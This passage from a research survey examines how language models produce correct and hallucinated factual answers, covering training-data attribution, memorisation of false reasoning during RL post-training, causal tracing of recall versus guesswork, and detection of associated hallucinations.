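Suppose an OLMo model writes "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, Oregon". The system would probably highlight "was born in Portland, Oregon" and show documents about other people. The model may have learned the phrase from those documents, but they would not support the claim about Johnston. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

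The system can also miss a real source that uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the matching text, leaving short fragments that many documents share. The test scored methods out of 100 on how high they ranked the true source. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, but did better on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable or function.

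Names of people and places cause a similar problem in ordinary prose, because a document can state a fact about Obama without using his name. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which person or thing each mention refers to, and its estimates of how often a fact appears are more accurate than those from string matching.

Even a perfect search for paraphrases would miss a fact that no single document states. If one page says that an architect was born in the same hospital as her brother, and another says that he was born in Leeds, a model might learn from the two together that she was born in Leeds. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues point out in *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) that facts about other things can give a model enough information to answer a question correctly or make an educated guess.

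In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues altered training documents that named both the subject and the answer of a fact, then retrained a model from a saved, partly trained copy. Such documents helped the model learn facts, but they did not fully explain what it learned.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. They removed every sentence they could find that named both the subject and the answer, and often those that named only one. Among 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

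That small net change combines larger losses and gains. The second model failed on 261 of the facts the first had learned, about 40%, but got roughly 160 others right that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, with fewer sentences about Warsaw in its training text, a model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic and more likely to answer "Prague". Some of the changes may also be noise, because the two models were trained on text in different orders. Still, the second model got about 60% of the learned facts right after the removal. A few of these probably survived because the filter missed unusual forms of a name, but finding nothing in a search for both names does not show that all of these answers were invented.

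*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian. A model still answered many questions correctly in Persian after Persian sentences that named both the subject and the answer were removed from its training data. The model may have carried the facts over from English, which a search of only the Persian text would not have shown.

### Estimating which documents mattered

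Influence functions avoid the need for matching words. They estimate how much a model's probability of giving an answer would change if training had left out a particular document. Retraining the model without the document would give a more direct result, but doing this for millions of documents is impossible in practice. The usual formula is:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document and *q* is the answer under study. *L* is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. The score is high when a change in the weights that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable. *H* is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers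 approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare recall with calculation. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems each. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematics problems.

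The documents that influenced answers to mathematics problems tended to show a method. For problems that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included pages explaining the calculation in code or mathematical notation in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced the others too, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern.

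A model can therefore give a correct answer that no document contains, without guessing, by applying a method it learned from many examples to the numbers in the prompt. Ruis and colleagues examined only 2.5 billion tokens of the training data and left out the later fine-tuning, so they could have missed a document with the exact solution. However, their sample did contain worked steps for many of the arithmetic problems, and these had low influence scores, which suggests that the models were not simply copying them.

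For facts, the results are harder to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues took each fact that their model had learned from sentences they later removed, and examined the ten sentences that most influenced it. Only 19% of these sentences named both the subject and the answer, while 66% named just one of them. A few contained only a phrase such as "capital of", sometimes with a different country. One explanation is that models build up facts and guesses from scattered mentions. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) supports this for false answers, linking some of them to associations between words in OLMo-7B's training data. Another explanation is that influence functions give too much weight to shared names and miss the sentences that matter.

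Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found strong evidence that the methods do miss true sources. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on made-up facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents each fact came from. TRAK, a common method, found about 90% of the true sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC, the method that Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. Adding documents that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. A simple keyword search did well throughout, because each made-up fact had distinctive words.

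Part of the problem is that the standard loss gives little weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. If the model gives the right token a probability of 99%, that token's gradient is 1% as large as under an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. The words that state a well-learned fact can therefore count for very little, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. When the alternative loss was used and only the highest-scoring tokens were counted, the share of true sources found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

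These methods can now cover much more text. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored all 160 billion tokens of a training corpus for models with up to 8 billion weights. But Sindlinger and colleagues report that this method was worse than keyword search at finding documents that state the fact in question. If no supporting document appears near the top of an influence ranking, that is also only weak evidence that the model invented its answer.

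### When a model memorises its own guesses

All of these methods assume that anything a model has learned came from text that someone collected. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes an exception. Many current models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but it reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning. A model asked for the tallest mountain in the world might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, withdraw the claim, and then answer "Mount Everest". Training would reinforce the sentence about Arizona along with the right answer.

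Atmakuru and Goyal tested six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, with 4 billion to 30 billion weights. They used 3,609 training questions from each of two sets: TriviaQA, and QuALITY, which asks about stories and articles that they had first trained the models on. From attempts that reached the right answer, they extracted false statements in the reasoning and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement and three other options. A statement *h* counted as recalled if the model chose it. They saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and defined a memorization score:

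*m*(*h*) = average recall of *h* at checkpoints after the model generated it − recall of *h* at the last checkpoint before

Average recall for Qwen3-8B on QuALITY, for example, rose from 76.09% to 82.23%, a score of 6.14 points. The average score across all models and both question sets was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from held-out questions, which the models never trained on. Statements from attempts with a wrong final answer scored between −3.01 and 1.15, which supports the idea that the reward caused the increase.

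On TriviaQA, false claims that a model had retracted scored almost the same as those it had not (3.8 and 3.9 points on average), and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. If this result extends to other training runs, the problem would be common, because between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement, depending on the model and question set.

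Memorization was generally strongest on the hardest questions, probably because the training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If rewards are 0 or 1, a successful attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 when it is the only success in eight, but about 0.4 when seven of the eight succeed. A false statement in a rare success is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a common success.

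The models also became less likely to reject the false statements after training reinforced them. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", the models chose it an average of 7.23 percentage points less often after this training. For held-out questions, the average change was only 0.07 points. The training used reinforcement learning, which can instead reward a model for abstaining.

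The increases lasted through a second pass over the training questions. To limit unwanted changes, researchers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This penalty reduced the score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points on average. A different training algorithm, PPO, gave similar results.

The multiple-choice measure has limits, which Atmakuru and Goyal partly acknowledge. A model that picks a false statement from a list may not produce it when answering in its own words. They also found that the probability of the statement given the original question rose sharply after the update, but this doesn't show how often the model would write it on its own. The other options may also have been too easy to reject. On QuALITY, they came from a model that had not seen the story, and the tested models already chose the false statement about 74% of the time before the update, when guessing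 would give 25%. In many cases, training therefore strengthened a tendency the model already had.

In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 had the correct fact as one of the other options. Over training, the number of these on which the model chose the correct fact fell from 27 to 15, while the number on which it chose its own false statement rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main result isn't just due to poor alternatives.

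A guess a model makes during training can thus become stored knowledge. Suppose a model guesses that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland while it reasons its way to a correct answer about something else. "Portland" is then an untraced answer. If training reinforces that answer enough, the model may later give it every time, and a test that treats the model's unaided answer as its stored knowledge will label it parametric. The average increase was 4.83 points, so this probably happens to only a small share of guesses, and the study doesn't measure how many false answers from widely used models began this way.

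A search of the pretraining data would not find the source of such an answer, because the model generated that source itself. A search that includes later training data would find it only if the developer had saved and indexed the model's attempts. Without those records, a researcher would probably classify the answer as Type C, or as Type A if the data contained Johnston's real birthplace, and could easily mistake a memorized answer for a new guess.

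## What happens inside a model when it guesses or follows a surface cue?

Searching the training data often doesn't show whether a model recalled an answer or guessed it. Researchers can instead compare the model's internal activity in the two cases. Saynova and colleagues did this with GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, after sorting the predictions into four kinds.

One of their examples is the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it learned where Lindgren was born, because it learned that people with such names are often Swedish, or because it picked a country almost at random. The answer is correct in all three cases, so checking its accuracy doesn't show how the model reached it.

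### Four scenarios and three tests

| Scenario | What the model does | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Retrieves a memorized fact about the subject | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |
| Heuristic recall | Answers confidently from a surface cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" |
| Guesswork | Gives the right type of answer without confidence | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" (the right answer is Philadelphia) |
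| Generic language modeling | Continues the text without stating a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |

Guesswork and heuristic recall both produce untraced answers. Saynova and colleagues use three tests to separate the scenarios:

- Does the prediction complete a fact? The prompt must name a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be the right type of thing. After "Astrid Lindgren was born in", "Sweden" passes but "a" does not.
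- Is the prediction stable across paraphrases? It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings. There are only five wordings for birthplaces, including "Astrid Lindgren is originally from", so "Sweden" would have to appear for all of them. A prediction that appears for just one wording counts as a guess.
- Does the prediction rest on a surface cue? Three filters look for cues that could have produced the answer without any knowledge of the subject.

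The name filter keeps the name but drops the question, asking the model to complete "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:". If "Sweden" is among the ten most probable answers, the prediction may be due to name bias. The prompt filter replaces the name with a pronoun, as in "She was born in". If "Sweden" is still in the top ten, the prediction may be due to prompt bias, meaning the wording alone suggests the answer. A lexical filter checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".

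The researchers also estimate whether the model is likely to have memorized a fact, using a popularity score based on Wikipedia page views in 2019. Their examples of exact recall are correct, confident predictions about subjects that score above 1,000, where they detected no cue. Their examples of guessing involve less popular subjects. For heuristic recall, they use a name generator to invent people, towns, bands and companies, because a model cannot have memorized facts about things that don't exist.

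The answer "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren would probably not fit any of the four groups. The name filter would likely flag it, which rules out exact recall, and Lindgren is a real person, which rules out heuristic recall. Saynova and colleagues wanted clean examples of each scenario, not a classification of every answer. As a result, the groups differ in more than how the model arrived at its answer. The recalled facts are about well-known subjects, while the cue-based answers are about invented ones with names like Balo Windhair, and this may explain some of the internal differences.

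The researchers accepted any of the model's top three predictions, so some of the guesses are also answers it would not normally give. For example, "Ohio" was its second choice for Joseph Clay.

Saynova and colleagues call their datasets PRISM, short for Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior. The 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues is also called PRISM but is unrelated.

### Causal tracing

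Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find out which internal states a prediction depends on. The method compares three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "Astrid Lindgren was born in" as usual. The researchers save its internal states and the probability it gives to "Sweden".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Astrid Lindgren", so that the model can no longer tell whom the question is about. The probability of "Sweden" usually falls.
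3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back some of the saved states, such as the MLP outputs at the last token of "Lindgren" in a few neighboring layers.

If the probability recovers, the prediction depended on the restored states. Saynova and colleagues measure the recovery as a share of what the noise removed:

recovery = (*P*restored − *P*corrupted) / (*P*clean − *P*corrupted)

Suppose "Sweden" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% in the restored run. The restored run recovers 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 60%. The researchers repeat the restored run for each layer and token position, then average the results over many prompts.

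Meng and colleagues found that recovery was high for MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and concluded that models recall facts there. Saynova and colleagues found a clear peak in recovery at that location only for exact recall. For guesses and generic text, late layers mattered most at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its next word. In the Lindgren example, that token is "in". Exact recall also had a late peak, but a much smaller one.

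For heuristic recall, no position was decisive. The subject's last token mattered more than it did for generic text, which suggests that the model used some stored information, perhaps about the name. The researchers nevertheless attribute both guesses and cue-based answers to late MLPs at the prompt's last token. Their evidence for cue-based answers comes mainly from a different measurement, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to see which word it favors. For these answers, the MLP outputs at the prompt's last token often favored the eventual answer.

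### Cutting attention to the subject

Attention knockout tests how information reaches the last token. In "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the model can use attention to copy information from the name directly to "in". The researchers block this connection in nine neighboring layers at a time and measure how much the answer's probability falls. They repeat this for the connection from the other words, "was born". The table combines their results for GPT-2 XL with those from causal tracing. The percentages are relative, so an 80% drop could take a probability from 50% to 10%.

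| Scenario | Most important location in causal tracing | Drop without attention to the subject | Drop without attention to the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the last token | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristic recall | No decisive location | About 0% | About 20% |
| Generic language modeling | Late layers at the last token | 7% | 50% |

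A recalled answer depends heavily on what the model has retrieved about the subject, while a guess depends about equally on the subject and the rest of the prompt. When GPT-2 XL predicts "Ohio" in a prompt about Joseph Clay, it may be combining an American-sounding name with a phrase that usually precedes a place name.

The result for heuristic recall is strange because a model can hardly use a name as a cue without reading it. Part of the explanation is that the average combines two kinds of cue. When the answer came from prompt bias, blocking attention to the subject made the answer more probable. This makes sense if the wording already suggests "Canada" and the name only adds distractions. When the answer came from name bias, blocking attention to the subject made the answer only slightly less probable.

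Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need further analysis. The effects could be small because the name reaches the last token indirectly. The vector for "born" could pick up information from "Lindgren" and pass it on to "in", and blocking the direct connection would not stop this.

### How many "known" facts were recalled?

Earlier work on fact recall often relied on CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues created. Meng and colleagues based their conclusions on 1,209 "known" prompts, which Saynova and colleagues later re-examined. The filters found possible cues in 510 of these prompts, with prompt bias alone in 335, name bias alone in 155, and both in 20. One prompt asked for the citizenship of Giuseppe Angeli, whose name alone could suggest the answer, "Italy". Another began "MacApp, a product created by", where "a product created by" may suggest "Apple" even without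 the product's name.

The filters also flagged 172 of the 365 prompts about obscure subjects (popularity scores below 1,000). Only 478 of the 1,209 prompts, about 40%, had a popular subject and no detected cue. Some of those answers could still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers could not test whether the answers were stable.

A flag means only that a cue was available. GPT-2 XL may well have memorized who made MacApp, so 510 is not a count of answers the model got from cues. But some prompts were clearly unsuitable. Eight contained "not", including "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", for which the dataset's correct answer was "French". For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more probable on average, so the model can't have needed the subject to produce it.

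Averaging may explain why the original study found such a clear recall pattern. Saynova and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a deliberate mixture of 330 recalled facts, 340 cue-based answers and 330 guesses. The average peaked in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, even though the cue-based answers and guesses, which made up 67% of the sample, did not clearly show this pattern on their own.

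An average can do this when one group has much larger effects than the others. If restoring those MLPs adds 30 percentage points to the probability of each recalled fact and 2 points to each of the other answers, the average gain is about 11 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from the third of prompts where the model recalled the fact, though the average looks like a moderate effect across the whole sample. Measuring recovery as a share of the lost probability weights the prompts more equally, and it made the peak smaller without removing it. The evidence about recall therefore still holds, but the audit undermines the assumption that every correct answer in such a sample was recalled.

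### Can the internal patterns identify a guess?

Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's scenario from its causal tracing results. Its inputs were the recovery at every layer for the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. After training on 750 examples of each scenario, the network reached an accuracy of 0.78 for Llama 2 7B, 0.74 for Llama 2 13B and 0.72 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.25 for chance.

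Generic text was the easiest scenario to recognize. With GPT-2 XL, the network correctly classified 227 of 250 generic-text prompts but only 138 of 250 guesses. It labeled most of the other guesses as heuristic recall or generic text. The most serious mistake for untraced answers is labeling them as recalled facts, which happened with 15 of the 250 guesses and 28 of the 250 cue-based answers. The network also misclassified 70 of the 250 recalled facts.

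These results are good evidence that the four groups differ inside the model, but the accuracy may be overstated. The recall group for GPT-2 XL had 1,322 prompts but only 191 distinct facts, so different wordings of the same fact may have appeared in both training and testing. The network may also have learned to recognize invented names or low probabilities rather than the guessing itself. When the researchers repeated causal tracing on the least probable predictions in each scenario, the last token mattered more. They take this to mean either that their test of confidence needs improvement or that models process probable and improbable answers differently.

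The filters also miss some cues. They found none for 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident predictions about invented subjects. The model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, perhaps because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Adolphe Trudeau" with Quebec. The recalled facts could include similar predictions about real people, although the popularity requirement should reduce their number.

The method would be slow as a practical detector. Measuring three tokens across the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL takes at least 144 restored runs for each prompt. Someone also has to mark the subject, which is easy in "Astrid Lindgren was born in" but harder in ordinary conversation. The experiments covered only short English prompts, most of which began with the subject.

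### Arithmetic from many partial rules

In arithmetic, a model can reach a specific answer by combining many weak cues. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that individual units in the MLPs, called neurons, respond to simple patterns in the numbers and slightly raise the probability of answers that fit. They concluded that the models neither work through the digits as a person would on paper nor store the answer to every problem.

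One neuron in Llama-3-8B is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron favors answers that end in 8, and a third favors answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two together allow 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer. The second and third neurons are invented, but researchers did find neurons that respond to digit patterns and remainders. Real neurons are less reliable than those in this example, so the model needs many of them.

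The model computes the answer mainly in its second half. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last token, where later MLPs build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still solved many of these problems, partly because other rules supported the right answer.

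In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more rules applied to the problems that the model got wrong, but on average those rules gave slightly less support to the right answer. The errors therefore didn't come from having too few rules. The model reached these wrong sums with rules that usually work, so the answers are untraced but not random.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not as an equation, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

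The result shows that these neurons carry the answer, but the copied activity came from a run that had already solved the same problem, so it may have contained the solution. Only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though the overlap was well above chance.

Other researchers explain arithmetic differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that models process numbers digit by digit, and describes a rival theory in which they represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation, somewhat like clock hands. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models encode a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits might use another method.

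### Evidence from newer models

Several studies have looked for the recall pattern in newer models without repeating the comparison of four scenarios. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied causal tracing to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, they found an important group of early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and a later group of states, mostly from attention, where the model produces its answer. The early group was easier to locate for facts the model considered highly probable, which fits the sensitivity to probability in the older models.

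The pattern varies between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found the usual MLP pattern in the GPT and Llama families. In small Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers at the subject's last token mattered more than the MLPs. Park and Jo found that early attention also contributed in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but less than the MLPs. A tool that looks for guesses by checking the middle-layer MLPs might therefore need adjusting for each family. Both studies used CounterFact, so their samples may also mix recalled facts with cue-based answers.

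A model can also lack access to the recall route. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares text prompts with images of the same subjects. All the language models tested had two locations for recall, an early one at the subject and a later one at the last token. LLaVA-style models, which add vision to an existing language model, used only the later location when the subject appeared in an image.

Two other studies use the word "guess" in different senses. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), guesses are the common words that early layers favor before later layers revise them, which happens even when the final answer is a recalled fact. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, studied passages that Pythia models could reproduce word for word from their training data. They counted a passage as guessed if the model could predict most of its second half from the first, for example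 because it repeated a pattern. Because of such passages, even an exact copy of a training text is weak evidence that a model memorized it. A classifier using the model's attention patterns separated guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages with an F1 score of at least 89% for each group.

Outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of current commercial models, so the evidence about surface cues comes from the models' answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday questions that contain a misleading cue. In one, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which suits the short distance but leaves the car at home. On 500 such questions, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions to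 trigger these errors, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

A further complication is that wrong answers can also depend strongly on the layers that models use for recall. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, switched off groups of neighboring MLPs in three models and measured how much each token depended on them:

*δ* = log *P*(token, intact model) − log *P*(token, MLPs switched off)

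If switching off the MLPs cuts a token's probability from 50% to 5%, *δ* is log 10, or about 2.3. The most important group was in layers 12–18 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20–26 of Mistral-7B. The scores were high for names, numbers and other factual tokens and near zero for function words. But unusually high scores were more common for hallucinated tokens than for correct ones. In the paper's example, the score spikes when the model writes "Finland" instead of "Estonia".

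Ryu and colleagues then made models less likely to choose tokens with very high scores. This raised Llama-3.1's exact-match score on TriviaQA from 35.7% to 39.8% but lowered it on another question set, Natural Questions, from 10.1% to 1.8%. The spikes therefore don't reliably show which answers are wrong. They do suggest that a model can use these layers heavily without recalling the right fact, since some false answers, known as associated hallucinations, also draw on what the model has learned about the subject.

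## How do real associations combine into a false answer?

If a model writes "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", it is probably using a real link between Obama and Chicago rather than guessing from the sound of his name. It learned the link because Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, so many documents mention both. The model gets only the relation wrong, since he was born in Honolulu.

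Cheang and colleagues call an error like this an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination, such as "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, depends much less on anything the model has learned about the subject. Cheang and colleagues contrast the false birthplace with the statement that Obama studied in Chicago, which they give as correct. But he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago, so their example also turns a real association with Chicago into a false statement.

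### Measuring dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues turned facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The missing fact was always a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They left out questions about places because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country, so the Obama example is only an illustration. They also left out citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name.

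Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each sentence with their most probable answer. The researchers labeled every correct answer a "factual association" and sorted the wrong ones in four steps:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded the probability of every possible next token.
2. They ran it again with attention to the subject's name blocked, as in attention knockout.
3. They measured how far the probabilities had shifted.
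4. They compared the shift with the average shift for correct answers. A wrong answer with a larger shift counted as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

The measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* holds the original probabilities, *Q* the probabilities after blocking, and *M* the average of the two, then:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

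With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. If blocking the name "Barack Obama" cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 70% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.30, with all other words treated as one group. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" from 15% to 10%, the divergence, calculated the same way, is about 0.004.

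| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this test, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. The share depended strongly on the subject's popularity, which the researchers estimated from monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group of people, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated hallucinations made up about 29% of the errors.

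Cheang and colleagues infer that associated hallucinations may be a substantial part of the errors people encounter in practice, because users ask more about well-known subjects. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on questions from real users.

### Why these errors resemble correct answers

Inside Llama-3-8B, the associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. The vectors for the subject's name had about the same length in both groups, but were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10–15. By layer 25, the last-token hidden states of two correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, meaning that they pointed in quite different directions. The average was about the same for two associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 for two unassociated ones. A likely reason for the higher similarity is that little information about the person had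 reached the last token, so the vectors mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared.

The researchers then tested whether common detection methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
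|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The probability of the answer did not help to find associated hallucinations, because the model assigned them probabilities as high as those of correct answers. The best probe did better than chance, but not by enough to be very useful. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of the associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correct answers.

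Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly indicate whether a model is drawing on what it has learned, and indicate little about whether the answer is true. A detector could therefore accept "Chicago" as correct recall while flagging "Portland".

Training the model to refuse had the same problem. In one version, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The last two rates are similar, so the model had apparently not learned to tell associated hallucinations from correct answers.

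When the researchers instead trained the model on associated hallucinations, the harder kind, little of the training carried over to new questions. The model declined only 33% of new questions with associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those with unassociated ones.

Training on unassociated hallucinations would also change the mix of remaining errors. If the refusal rates held across all 12,293 questions, the model would avoid about 6,450 errors but lose about 1,030 correct answers. Associated hallucinations, the kind that detectors miss, would rise from 16% to about 43% of its errors.

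### How reliable are the labels?

The threshold is an average, so many correct answers must have shifts below it. Those answers still count as recall, but wrong answers with the same shifts count as unassociated. The unassociated group therefore mixes pure guesses with errors that depend moderately on the subject, and 1,406 is probably an undercount of the errors that involve a real association.

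The threshold also selects the wrong answers that most resemble strong recall, so some of the similarity that the study reports comes from this selection. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their results on attention. As a further check, they disturbed the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and found that both mattered much more for correct answers and associated hallucinations than for unassociated hallucinations. This supports their account, but the check isn't fully independent because all these measurements track the same information through the model.

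Unassociated hallucinations mostly concern obscure people. Popularity alone separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, so a probe that scores 0.93 may partly be detecting obscure names. Testing the probe on correct and wrong answers about equally well-known people would show how much of its score depends on popularity.

The researchers counted lucky guesses as factual associations because they did not sort correct answers by how the model reached them. There are probably few lucky guesses, since a model will rarely guess a father's name or an exact date of birth correctly. Any that were included would have lowered the average shift and so moved some errors into the associated group.

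An answer can depend on a name without depending on knowledge of the person. A model that has never encountered a certain Hiroshi Tanaka may still guess a Japanese first name for his father, and would answer differently if it could not read "Hiroshi Tanaka". The test could label this an associated hallucination, although Saynova and colleagues would call it heuristic recall. Such cases may be uncommon, since blocking attention to the name hardly affected cue-based answers in GPT-2 XL.

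### Is an associated hallucination stored knowledge?

The answer "Chicago" arguably counts as stored knowledge. The link between Obama and Chicago is in the model's weights, and the answer depends on it as strongly as a correct answer would. The test by Tighidet and colleagues would record "Chicago" as parametric knowledge, because it accepts whatever a model answers unaided. If the model also said "Chicago" under every wording of the question, its behavior would match that of a model that had learned a popular misconception.

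The case against tracing the answer to stored knowledge is that a link between two names is not a fact about a birthplace. The model may have learned that Obama worked in Chicago, and even that he was born in Honolulu, without ever learning that he was born in Chicago. On this reading, the answer is untraced even though its pieces have a source, because the definition requires only one unsupported step, which here is the relation "born in".

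The second reading seems better, except where the model has learned the false claim itself. Rewording the question can help distinguish these cases. If the model usually answers "Honolulu" across different wordings, it has stored the right fact but sometimes fails to use it. A model that never gives that answer may have stored the false claim, or it may combine the same associations the same way each time.

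Hu and colleagues provide evidence that newer models make errors that contradict facts they can recall. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question had a short biography that could describe either person, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, the model must say whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". A model that picks Einstein has followed the strong link between his name and relativity and missed the word "not".

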